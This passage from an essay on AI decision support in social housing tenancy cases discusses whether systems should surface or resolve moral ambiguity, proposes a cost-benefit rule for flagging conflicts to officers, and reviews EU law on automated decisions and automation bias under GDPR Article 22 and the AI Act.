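A system that followed the more probable moral view would end the tenancy, although waiting carries much less risk of serious wrong. That comparison assumes that we can compare the size of a wrong across different moral views, which is disputable. A system can also cause needless harm by choosing arbitrarily between options that satisfy its values. If it considers only equal treatment, and both two weeks' notice and two months' notice satisfy that value, it might as easily give the brother two weeks as two months. A landlord can still treat like cases alike under a rule that takes both views into account, and the head of housing can write that rule after seeing the conflict.

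A last reason to resolve moral ambiguity is that neutrality can be a way of avoiding blame. An adviser who says of every file that "the policy can support either" will never be wrong, but won't help anyone decide. If the profitable sublet is a clear case, the system should say so.

### Choosing what to surface

Critics dispute the assumption that showing decision makers moral ambiguity leaves the moral question to them, because choosing what to show is already a moral choice. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* argues that AI systems exercise authority before anyone decides anything, by defining what the decision is about, for example by treating need as a predicted cost and merit as a score. A housing system that describes a case as "arrears against hardship" leaves out the possibility that the real problem is a benefits office that stopped a payment.

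Surfacing moral ambiguity is not neutral, as the objection says, because any list of considerations omits some, and the wording and order favour one side or the other. But resolving the ambiguity involves all the same choices, plus the weighting that decides the case. As with Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities, surfacing leaves that larger judgement to the officer, even though it cannot avoid smaller ones. If the objection counts against surfacing, it counts more strongly against making recommendations.

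Showing moral ambiguity could be worse than giving a bare verdict when the system leaves out something important. Suppose it lists fairness to other tenants in one column and the cost of finding a new tenant in the other, but omits the brother. An officer who reads the columns may think she has seen both sides, whereas if she had read only "proceed", she might at least have suspected that there was more to know.

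The objection therefore limits surfacing but does not defeat it. A system should not describe its list as complete, and the officer should be able to trace each item to its source page. The tenant should also see the list and be able to add to it before the officer decides. *The Illusion of Opting* criticizes debates about human oversight for focusing on the professional using the system and neglecting the person whose life is at issue. That person is well placed to notice what is missing, as the tenant would be in this case, seeing at once that the list leaves out the brother.

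### When a flag is worth the officer's time

Officers can't give every file the same attention, so the landlord needs a rule for when the system should flag a conflict. A flag is worth showing if

p × S > c

where p is the chance that it changes the decision, S is how much is at stake if it does, and c is the attention it uses. To compare them we can express S as the amount of staff time that would be worth spending to get the decision right. Suppose that this is 100 hours when someone might lose a home, and that each flag takes ten minutes.

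| Case | p | S | p × S | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the hardship clause covers the brother | 30% | 100 hours | 30 hours | Yes |
| Whether to end the profitable sublet | 0.1% | 100 hours | 6 minutes | No |
| Whether to waive a small late fee | 40% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | No |

The late fee is the most contested of the three, but too little depends on it. Hardly anyone would change their mind about the sublet, though it is serious.

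Flagging all 1,000 cases would take 167 hours, while flagging only the 80 contested ones would take 13. Suppose a flag changes the decision in a quarter of the contested cases and in one in a thousand of the others. Flagging the contested cases would then change 20 decisions, or one for every 40 minutes of work. Flagging the other 920 would take another 153 hours and change about one more. If the extra flags also caused warning fatigue, so that only a fifth of the contested flags changed a decision, flagging everything would change about 17 decisions, fewer than the 20 changed by flagging only the contested cases.

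Measuring S requires choosing whose values to use, because a changed decision is not automatically a better one. If the system used its own weighting, it would have no reason to flag a conflict it had already resolved, because by that weighting "proceed" is the best decision and a flag could only lead to a worse one. The values therefore have to come from outside the system. The landlord should set them, because it answers for the decision, and it should consult tenants and the people they care for, because they bear the consequences.

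When defensible views differ about how much is at stake, the landlord should use the view that gives the highest S. Averaging them could make the brother's home count for very little if few officers put care first, and the flag is meant to alert the officers who would otherwise overlook him. The landlord would also have to say which views are defensible, because otherwise one person who thought every late fee was a serious wrong could get every file flagged.

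Estimating p is hard. With 100 hours at stake, a flag is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 600 chance of changing the decision, and no system can reliably tell 1 in 600 from 1 in 1,000. The landlord would have to rank the files by p × S, flag them in that order until time runs out, and have officers read a random sample of the rest in full. If the officers found another brother, the landlord would need to correct the estimates.

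Under the rule, a flag is also useless if it doesn't change the decision. Hills and Susienka would disagree, because an officer who ends the tenancy knowing about the brother has acted differently from one who didn't know, even though the brother loses his home either way. A landlord that agrees with them could require officers to read about anyone who would lose a home, regardless of the formula's result, and use the rule to decide what else to show them.

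### What the law requires

In the European Union, having a person sign off on a decision does not always exempt an institution from the rules on automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in December 2023 (case C-634/21), after a bank refused a woman a loan when SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, sent it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract.

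A tenancy is a contract, so the judgment could apply to a landlord whose officers nearly always end tenancies when an outside company's score reaches 0.72. The tenant could then have a right to human intervention and to contest the result. The court did not say how often decisions must match the score to count as "drawing strongly" on it, and its ruling concerned a probability score. It is less clear whether a five-line summary could also count as the decision, though a summary that omits the brother may determine the outcome as much as a score does.

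Article 14 of the EU's AI Act explicitly names automation bias. Providers of "high-risk" systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. This duty does not yet apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some decisions about essential public services. It was due to apply from August 2026, but a new regulation postponed it to 2 December 2027 without changing the oversight requirements, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU has only gained time. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

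The landlord's system might not count as high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that only perform a preparatory task for a listed decision, unless they profile people. A score that predicts whether a tenant will pay is profiling, but a vendor could argue that a summary is only preparatory. Where Article 14 applies, it concerns the officer's ability to oversee the system and does not explicitly require the output to mention a moral conflict. A vendor could print "proceed" beside a warning about automation bias without telling the officer about the brother.
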